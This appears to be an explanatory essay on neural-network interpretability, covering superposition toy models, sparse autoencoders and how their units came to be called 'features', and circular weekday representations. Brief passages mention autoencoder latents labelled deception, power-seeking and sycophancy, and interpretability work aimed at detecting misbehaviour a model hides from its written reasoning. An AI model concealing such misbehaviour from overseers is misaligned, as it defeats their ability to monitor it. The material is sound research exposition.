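Nobody had clearly demonstrated this kind of superposition in a neural network, so Elhage and colleagues built one small enough to understand completely. It receives $n$ numbers, squeezes them into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to reconstruct them:

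$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU is the step that sets negative values to zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that carries input $x_i$, and $b$ holds one bias per input. Each input is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each input:

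$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

With five inputs and two dimensions, the number of inputs the network represents depends on their sparsity. If the inputs are never zero, the network represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it represents four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

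The smallest case, two inputs in one dimension, shows why. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If the inputs are (0.8, 0), then $h = 0.8$, the values before the ReLU are (0.8, −0.8), and the output is (0.8, 0), which matches the inputs. The inputs (0, 0.6) are also recovered correctly. The scheme fails only when both inputs are active. For example, if the inputs are (0.8, 0.6), then $h = 0.2$ and the output is (0.2, 0).

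Whether sharing a dimension reduces the error depends on how often both inputs are active. Suppose the two are equally important, and let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that an input is active. If the network gives the whole dimension to one input and always outputs the average for the other, its expected error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If the two inputs share the dimension as above, the expected error is $p^2/3$. For inputs that are always active, sharing gives four times the error, 0.333 against 0.083. For inputs active a tenth of the time, it gives about a ninth of the error, 0.003 against 0.031. Sharing has the lower error when $p$ is below $4/7$. Elhage and colleagues varied both the sparsity and the relative importance of the inputs, and found that trained networks switch abruptly between such strategies, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

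The ReLU is essential. Without it, the output in the first example would be (0.8, −0.8), and the −0.8 would add to the loss. A purely linear version of the network never benefits from representing more inputs than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one input is active, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference. For example, neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so with vectors of length one, an input of 1 adds 0.31 to the output for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 cancels this but also lowers the output for the active input to 0.69, which the network can partly offset by using longer vectors.

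A larger experiment used 20 inputs and 5 dimensions, with importance $I_i = 0.7^i$, so the last input was little more than a thousandth as important as the first. A linear network always represented only the five most important inputs. The ReLU network did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, it began to represent more inputs, starting by placing less important ones in opposite pairs while the most important ones kept dimensions to themselves. At high sparsity, every input it represented shared its dimensions with others. A network with 80 inputs and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, although Redwood found that the boundaries between strategies look quite different with other activation functions.

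None of these networks has neurons in its middle layer, because $h$ can be rotated freely. To create neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU there and trained networks with ten inputs and five neurons. When inputs were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one input. When they were active 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the five neurons represented eight inputs and every neuron was polysemantic. In between, some neurons represented one input and others represented several, as in InceptionV1. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so they show the optimum more than what training typically finds.

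### Who chose the features?

In all of these experiments, the features are the numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$, which Elhage and colleagues supplied themselves. Because they "don't have any ground truth for features" in real data, they generated artificial data with the properties they believed features have: sparsity, unequal importance, and greater numbers than the available neurons. They describe $x$ as the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The experiments thus start from the large-network definition and test what happens when a smaller network has to represent the same features.

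The experiment shows that superposition can occur, and we can observe it directly in these networks because we know which features went in. It doesn't identify the features of a real model. A researcher studying InceptionV1 sees only the equivalent of $h$, with no list of input features to compare it with. Elhage and colleagues could only check that the toy results fit what they knew about real networks. For instance, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which presumably represent rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. They still thought it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

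The definition also depends partly on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues note that when all inputs are equally important and never zero, there is no reason to prefer the original list of inputs to another, and the network represents them with arbitrary directions. "Cat" and "car" make a better description than their sum and difference because cats and cars are each usually absent. If some properties that matter to a real model are not sparse, this reason for preferring one list to another is much weaker.

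### Properties that each earn a neuron

The large-network definition is hard to apply because the network it refers to usually doesn't exist. Testing whether a suspected property is a feature would require training ever larger models and looking for its neuron, and failing to find one would prove nothing, because the next model might have it. The definition also requires a "sufficiently large" network without specifying its task, which affects what neurons the network has. Olah and colleagues were unsurprised to find many neurons for dogs in InceptionV1, since so many ImageNet categories are dogs. A network of the same size trained for a different task could well have none.

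In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) raises a deeper objection to the phrase "properties of the input". He argues that the definition makes sense only if the world already divides into such properties and a large enough network would give each of them its own unit. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at DeepMind, doubts both. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of the breeds. If "dog" and "greyhound" are both simple, it is also unclear whether a network should have a unit for each or treat one as a variation of the other.

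Smith also imagines a model whose inputs are circles, triangles and squares, each in one of three colours. Six units are enough to describe every input, three for colour and three for shape. A model with more room could instead use nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". Smith makes this point about autoencoders with too many units, but the large-network definition has the same problem, because it doesn't guarantee that larger networks will represent more basic concepts. If very large networks did dedicate neurons to red triangles, then red triangles would be features, and the definition would give no reason to prefer the simpler description in terms of colour and shape.

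The definition may also leave things out. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the program's input. If language models have internal variables of this kind, a list of input properties will omit them.

Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, and calls the evidence for this considerable, but questions the stronger idea that a long enough list of interpretable directions would describe a model completely. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong". The colour and shape example shows that the definition relies on an unproven assumption about how large networks would behave. It doesn't show that the stronger idea is wrong, since the example is imaginary and large networks may in fact settle on six units.

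### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition does not seem to be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues eliminated it by training models in which few neurons could be active at once, and in the extreme case only one, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain the result with a model that has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text contains four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all are equally common, and each determines a different next token. The model's loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

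Suppose the neuron fires only on A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty and loses nothing in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters it has to spread its bets over three tokens, at a cost of ln 3 each time:

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always knows which pair the answer belongs to and has to guess between two tokens:

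$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The polysemantic neuron performs better, so training will favour it. The model discards the distinction between A and B because vague information about everything is more useful here than precise information about A alone. It hasn't stored A and B along separate, overlapping directions, and no later layer could distinguish A from B using the neuron's output. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in a neuron, and superposition is one possible cause of it.

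The polysemantic neuron's advantage depends on the loss. If we score the same two strategies by squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both have an error of exactly 0.5. Bricken and colleagues note that training with squared error may favor neither strategy, or may even favor the clean neuron. "Toy Models of Superposition" used squared error throughout, but language models are trained with cross-entropy, so the clean neurons in the toy networks are weaker evidence about language models than they seem.

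The example also bears on the large-network definition. If the model has a second neuron, one neuron can fire on A and B and the other on A and C. The four combinations of on and off then identify the four features, and the loss can fall almost to zero although neither neuron is dedicated to a single feature. This solution uses superposition, with four features in two dimensions. A bigger network would have room for a neuron dedicated to A, but adding one would barely reduce the loss. Size alone therefore doesn't ensure that a network will reliably dedicate a neuron to each property it can distinguish. Some other condition is needed, such as properties that often occur together and would interfere without dedicated neurons.

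Bricken and colleagues gave up on building language models whose neurons each represent a single feature and turned to sparse autoencoders, which they trained with squared error. They took no position on whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any single model.

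## How sparse autoencoder units came to be called features (2023 onward)

"Toy Models of Superposition" defined a feature as an input property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Such networks mostly don't exist, so researchers couldn't use the definition to search a real model for features. A sparse autoencoder makes a search possible by producing a list of directions from a model's activation vectors, without anyone having to specify beforehand which input properties to look for. Researchers soon called these directions "features", the word they had already been using for what they hoped to find.

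### Two layers and a penalty

A sparse autoencoder receives an activation vector $x$ and tries to output the same vector, using only a few directions from a long list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder first computes one number for each latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i.$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$ from the input. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ holds the weights with which latent $i$ reads the remainder, and $b_e$ holds one bias per latent. The result $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds everything up:

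$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the *L1 penalty*, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could rebuild its input in countless ways, most of them with many latents active at once. The directions all have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

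Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4), the biases are zero, and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are all available. Two combinations rebuild the vector exactly:

$$3\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0, 1) = (3, 4), \qquad 5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (3, 4).$$

Both descriptions reconstruct this vector with zero error, so they differ only in their L1 penalty, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first and 5 for the second. Training therefore favours the second, and a researcher who inspects the autoencoder will report (0.6, 0.8) as the active feature. This result can depend on the choice of penalty. If the penalty were on the squares of the activations, the two descriptions would tie at 25, since 3² + 4² = 5².

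Now suppose the model arrived at (3, 4) by adding 3 units of a direction for the word "the" to 4 units of a direction for physics text. Replacing both with one latent for "the" in physics text lowers the L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues unexpectedly found many latents like this, including over a hundred in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They conceded that the L1 penalty might be favoring sparsity too strongly, but they suspected that the model does use such combinations to some extent. A model that represents "the" and physics separately can only add together the predictions that go with each, while a combined representation allows sharper predictions.

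The penalty also makes activations too small. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the total loss from using (0.6, 0.8) at activation $a$ is $(5 - a)^2 + 0.4a$, which is lowest at $a = 4.8$ instead of 5. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that reduce this shrinkage. A gated autoencoder uses one mechanism to choose which latents are active and another to set their size, and applies the penalty only to the choice. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. With $K = 1$, only the direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild (3, 4) exactly. With $K = 2$, both descriptions are possible and have the same loss.

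Each latent also has two vectors, its row in the encoder and its direction in the decoder, and they usually differ. If the rows in the example equalled the directions, the encoder would output 3, 4 and 5 for the vector (3, 4), and the decoder would rebuild it as (6, 8), twice the original. Training therefore has to tilt the rows away from one another. The latent with direction (1, 0) could have the row (1, −0.75), which gives 3 for the vector (3, 0) but 0 for (3, 4). Neel Nanda, who reproduced the main results of "Towards Monosemanticity" on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two vectors, where 1 would mean they point the same way. Researchers normally use "feature direction" to mean the decoder's vector.

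Some latents stop firing during training. The ReLU blocks any adjustment to a latent's weights while the latent is inactive, so one that never fires cannot recover on its own. At four points early in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly, and an encoder row with a small norm pointing the same way. This *resampling* increased the number of latents they could interpret.

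### From photographs to activation vectors

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program learn to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. The learned elements looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, which many cells in the brain's primary visual cortex also respond to. They called this *sparse coding*, and finding such elements is known as *dictionary learning*. Because they were decomposing photographs, each element was a pattern in the input. Interpretability researchers decompose a network's activity instead, so they have to work out separately which input property, if any, each element corresponds to.

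Researchers had applied these methods to word embeddings and to one 12-layer transformer before "Toy Models of Superposition" suggested them as a remedy for superposition. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey's group with then focusing on sparse autoencoders while Bricken's group was still exploring several approaches.

Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for sparse coding but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activity that the model itself cannot access. Computing the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases, and a transformer's layers are certainly not doing it. An autoencoder's encoder does nearly the same arithmetic as an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to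 the model's.

In September 2023, a few weeks before "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They called two things features and, when discussing how they relate, distinguished "dictionary features", which are units of the autoencoder, from "real-world features", which are things in the text. Ideally, a dictionary feature activates only on text that has one particular real-world feature. Their dictionary feature 556 activated on apostrophes, but not all of them. Two others covered the apostrophes in words such as "they'll" and "don't". Having two terms makes it easy to say that one real-world feature corresponds to several dictionary features.

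### The evidence in "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a decomposition to be useful for understanding a network. People should be able to describe when each feature is active. They should also be able to describe its effects on later computation, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the features should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

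They tested these conditions mainly on one dictionary, A/1, which has 4,096 latents for the transformer's 512 neurons. For the first condition, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only the examples that activate them most are shown, so Jermyn rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score out of 14 was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means Jermyn could not guess what the typical neuron stood for. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. In a similar test on a larger scale, Claude wrote an explanation for each unit and used it to judge which next tokens the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per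 cent for guessing.

For the second condition they used ablation, removing one latent's contribution at a time as they had with the Arabic-script latent. The latent A/1/2937 fires on DNA sequences and also on the characters 5'-, which biologists often write before such a sequence. Removing it made the model's predictions of the following letters worse. "DNA comes next" therefore describes this latent at least as well as "this text is DNA". Bricken and colleagues note that one can interpret every feature they found in this model both as a response to the input and as an action on the output. Elhage and colleagues had defined features as properties of the input, which covers only the first interpretation.

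For the third condition, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21 per cent as much as switching the layer off did, so A/1 preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about these percentages because they expected each further gain to require more and more features.

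They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and trained a separate autoencoder on it. For the typical latent in A/1, the best match in the second dictionary had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

These results show that the latents are much better units for describing this layer than its neurons. They don't identify one dictionary as correct, because two different dictionaries could both meet all three conditions, just as two descriptions of (3, 4) are both exact.

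### "We call these directions features"

Bricken and colleagues change how they use the word "feature" within a page of "Towards Monosemanticity". They reason that if directions in activation space are interpretable, there may be some basic set of meaningful directions from which the more complex ones are made. They write, "We call these directions features". A feature in this sense is part of the model, and whether a model has any is an open question.

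They then introduce the autoencoder, calling its encoder's outputs "feature activations" and the columns of its decoder matrix "feature directions". In an appendix they write that the hidden-layer activations "are our learned features". A feature in this sense is part of the autoencoder, so it is certain to exist once someone has built the autoencoder. The word "learned" distinguishes this sense of "feature", but they often leave it out.

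When Bricken and colleagues discuss latents that went wrong, they use "feature" both for any hidden unit of the autoencoder and for a meaningful direction. They report that 168 of the 4,096 "learned features" in A/1 are "dead", meaning that they never fired on 100 million examples. A hidden unit can be dead in this way, but it would be odd to call a meaningful direction dead. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. Bricken and colleagues thought that such rarely firing latents were probably an artefact of the autoencoder's training and not a real property of the transformer, yet they still counted them among the 4,096 features. Elsewhere they write that each autoencoder neuron would ideally be a meaningful feature or completely dead, which reserves "feature" for units that are meaningful.

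Nanda's replication shows how hard it can be to tell whether a unit should be called a feature. More than half of the units in that autoencoder fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. Nanda could not interpret the direction they shared. But it appeared again when the autoencoder was trained from a different random seed, and Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a property of the model.

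When Bricken and colleagues return to the original sense of the word, they write "true features" in quotation marks, meaning the members of an idealised set that an autoencoder of unlimited size might find. They also use this sense when they say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features. There is no doubt that the autoencoder A/1 has 4,096 hidden units, but because these are also called features, a reader can easily become just as certain that the model is composed of features.

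The usage had a precedent in machine learning, where researchers had long called the activations of any network's hidden layer its "learned features", as Bengio and colleagues did in 2012. A sparse autoencoder has a hidden layer, so by that convention its activations are learned features whether or not they mean anything. Interpretability researchers had meanwhile come to use "feature" for a meaningful property with its own direction. The phrase "the autoencoder's features" could have either meaning, and a reader of interpretability papers will naturally assume the second.

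### The Golden Gate Bridge and other units in Claude

Templeton and colleagues moved from a tiny research model to Claude 3 Sonnet, using the version Anthropic then had in production. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors. The share of dead latents was about 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one, and higher in the largest.

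The best-known latent, 34M/31164353, fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. It can fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges.

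When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that pushing the activity along this direction affects the output in the way the label suggests. This agreement wasn't guaranteed, because they had chosen the label only from texts where the latent was active and tested it where the latent was inactive. The experiment does not show what the direction does in normal use, since no ordinary text drives the latent that high.

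Other latents have subtler labels. One fires on division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Holding it at a high value made Claude report an error in correct code, and holding it at a strongly negative value made Claude ignore a real error and give the output the corrected code would have produced. Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. Holding this latent at a high value made Claude say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and explain that it returned the sum.

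Templeton and colleagues point out a gap in the evidence. They measured whether the bridge is present when the latent fires by having Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand examples. They found it much harder to tell whether the latent fires whenever the bridge is present, because nobody has an unbiased sample of all the text about a concept, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

The claims in this paper are about Claude. Templeton and colleagues expect Sonnet to contain "features demonstrating depth and clarity of understanding" because they consider it a sophisticated model. They then look for these features among the units of their autoencoder. Their abstract lists features "representing deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, and bias", which someone who skips the methods could take as a list of Claude's dispositions. They warn against that reading because knowing about lies,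 being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things.

Shu and colleagues' survey goes further and attributes a latent for "sycophantic praise" to "certain neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet". The latent is a unit in the autoencoder, and no one has shown that Claude has such a neuron. Templeton and colleagues had taken a random sample of latents from their smallest dictionary and searched all of Claude's earlier layers for the neuron that best matched each one. For 82 per cent of the latents, the correlation with that neuron was 0.3 or less.

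### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point, but not how a layer turns one pattern of activity into the next. A *transcoder* addresses this. It has the same kind of encoder, decoder and penalty, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\Big\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

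Each latent now detects something in the layer's input and adds something to the layer's output, like the imagined neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" and adds "basketball".

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs* for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, ran a prompt, and kept the attention patterns fixed. They could then calculate how much each active latent contributed to the latents in later layers and to the final answer. The graph shows the latents as points labelled as features, and the contributions as arrows between them. Because the graph describes the substitute network, the researchers added separate terms for whatever the transcoders failed to predict, and checked their conclusions by intervening on Haiku itself.

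Using transcoders, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that when the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for the second line before writing any of that line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later confirmed this sort of planning in a newer model by another method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

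By late 2025 researchers could call these units features with little mention of the dictionary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues asked why Haiku gives wrong answers to two-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. Its accuracy on 129 questions fell from 100 to 48.1 per cent. They note in a parenthesis that they use "dictionary features" from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In their findings, they call these "harm detection" features and a single "refusal" feature of the model. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the feature's direction affects Haiku's answers, but weaker evidence that Haiku has one unit for refusal, since the crosscoder would have divided the activity into units in any case.

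### Describing activity in words

A dictionary limits researchers to descriptions that are weighted sums of items from a fixed list. The list is incomplete, and a person or another model still has to work out what each item means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which don't use such a list.

Such an autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only these paragraphs and tries to output the original vector. During training, the verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original:

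$$r = -\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ is the text and AR is the reconstructor. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. After this practice the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors, and after full training 60 to 80 per cent.

The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in other languages.

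They also repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the end of the line about grabbing a carrot, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. In that text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the second line then ended in the new rhyme. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

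The descriptions can be false. For a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable and keep the style of summaries because the verbalizer was first trained on summaries and a second penalty keeps it close to that starting point. The researchers' choices therefore shape these descriptions, as the L1 penalty shapes a dictionary.

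This method produces no latents to count or call features. A sentence such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" is a direct claim about what the model represents, and anyone can see that it might be wrong, whereas the phrase "feature 31164353" does not make that possibility clear.

Two of the groups that did much of the work on sparse autoencoders have changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda and Smith, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that can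 improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People who read only a model's text may miss more problems as a result, so methods that inspect its activations are more urgent.

Sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a new "turn-averaged" version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. In the October issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved "lens", which reads a model through a single linear map at each intermediate layer. They call what it reads out "concepts".

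## Days of the week: a feature that needs two dimensions

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has one direction and a single number for its strength. Days of the week fit this format badly because they form a cycle, and moving along a direction never leads back to the start. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reported that several language models place the seven days in order around a circle, and argued that the whole circle is one two-dimensional feature. An early version of the paper circulated in 2024 and led other researchers to revise what they meant by a "linear" representation.

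### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from Monday ($k = 0$) to Sunday ($k = 6$) and place day $k$ at the angle $2\pi k/7$ on a circle of radius one, so that its coordinates are

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). On the horizontal axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday also share a value, and so do Thursday and Friday. The vertical axis gives seven different values but puts the days out of order, with Monday, at 0, between Thursday at 0.43 and Friday at −0.43. No single axis can keep every day next to its neighbours, because the week is a cycle and any ordering along a line separates at least one neighbouring pair.

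With both coordinates, adding days becomes a rotation. Moving $d$ days ahead turns the point through the angle $2\pi d/7$. For two days after Saturday, the angle is about 103 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ -0.97 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is Monday. On a number line, 5 + 2 would give day 7, and the model would need another step to turn day 7 into day 0.

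### When two dimensions belong together

Any two numbers can be written as a pair, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a pair is really one thing. They define a feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to a list of numbers. This is as permissive as the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, except that it allows several numbers. The restriction comes from the word *irreducible*. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its numbers into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

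- They are *separable*, meaning that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so knowing one part gives no information about the other. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- They are a *mixture*, meaning that $p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b)$ with $0 < w < 1$, where the two terms cover different cases. The symbol $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, so a share $w$ of the inputs needs fewer dimensions. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

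The weekday circle is not separable, because a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, for example, leaves only two possible vertical coordinates. Taken literally, the equation for a mixture is satisfied by seven exact points, since a line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two-sevenths of them. It is not satisfied by a continuous circle, since a line meets the circle in at most two of its infinitely many points. It therefore matters whether the model represents anything between the days.

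Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a feature is by degree. Their separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. The weekday points in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, scored 0.95 bits on the first index and 0.475 on the second, making them less reducible than a typical group of points in the search. Engels and colleagues concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

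They also rewrote Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis. In the new version, an activation vector is

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix that places them in a small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others. If every list has one entry, this is the old hypothesis.

### One latent for each day

Suppose we train a sparse autoencoder on the ideal circle. A latent's activation can't be negative, but four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every day. Tuesday is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up", so its L1 penalty is 1.40, and the average over the week is 1.27. Seven latents, each pointing at one day, also reconstruct the circle exactly, but the penalty is only 1 for every day, so training favours them over the four.

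A researcher who inspected this dictionary would find a Monday latent, a Tuesday latent and so on. All seven labels would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the seven directions lie in one plane in calendar order. If the researcher assumed that each latent represents a separate concept, they would count seven concepts where the model might have one variable with seven values.

Engels and colleagues looked for such structures by grouping latents with similar directions. In their simplest procedure, they linked two latents if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded a threshold, and treated each connected group as one cluster. On the ideal circle, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, each day links only to its neighbours, but these links still connect all seven days into one cluster. They then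 rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster's latents alone and plotted the results along their main directions of variation.

In GPT-2, this revealed ordered circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, it revealed circles for days and months. The first direction of variation usually corresponded to intensity and set the circle's radius, so the overall shape was more like a cone.

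The three GPT-2 clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 when Engels and colleagues combined the two indices into one score. The months cluster fell to 105th when they combined the indices differently. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them.

### What models do with the circle

To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, roughly what guessing would give, so a model that has a circle can't necessarily calculate with it.

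For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to a circle. They moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. This method usually worked better than replacing only the five main directions of variation.

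They repeated the test on Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering latents. They subtracted the score of the answer for the new day from the score of the original answer, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher. At layer 8 the average was −2.01 with the clustered plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the task. When they applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the clustered one still gave −2.32, but the fitted one gave 0.029 and no longer worked. The plane from the autoencoder was more robust than the one from the supervised method, although no single latent in the autoencoder represented the circle.

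These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add days by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model above, uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model combines the inputs at layer 18 on the last token, where the researchers could find no circle for the answer. They found that circle reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

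The best evidence comes from copying the relevant part of the activity from a month question into an ordinary sum. When the source was "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, and sometimes 114, but never a month. Over 60 per cent of such transfers gave the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Only 28 neurons at layer 18 perform most of this computation, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

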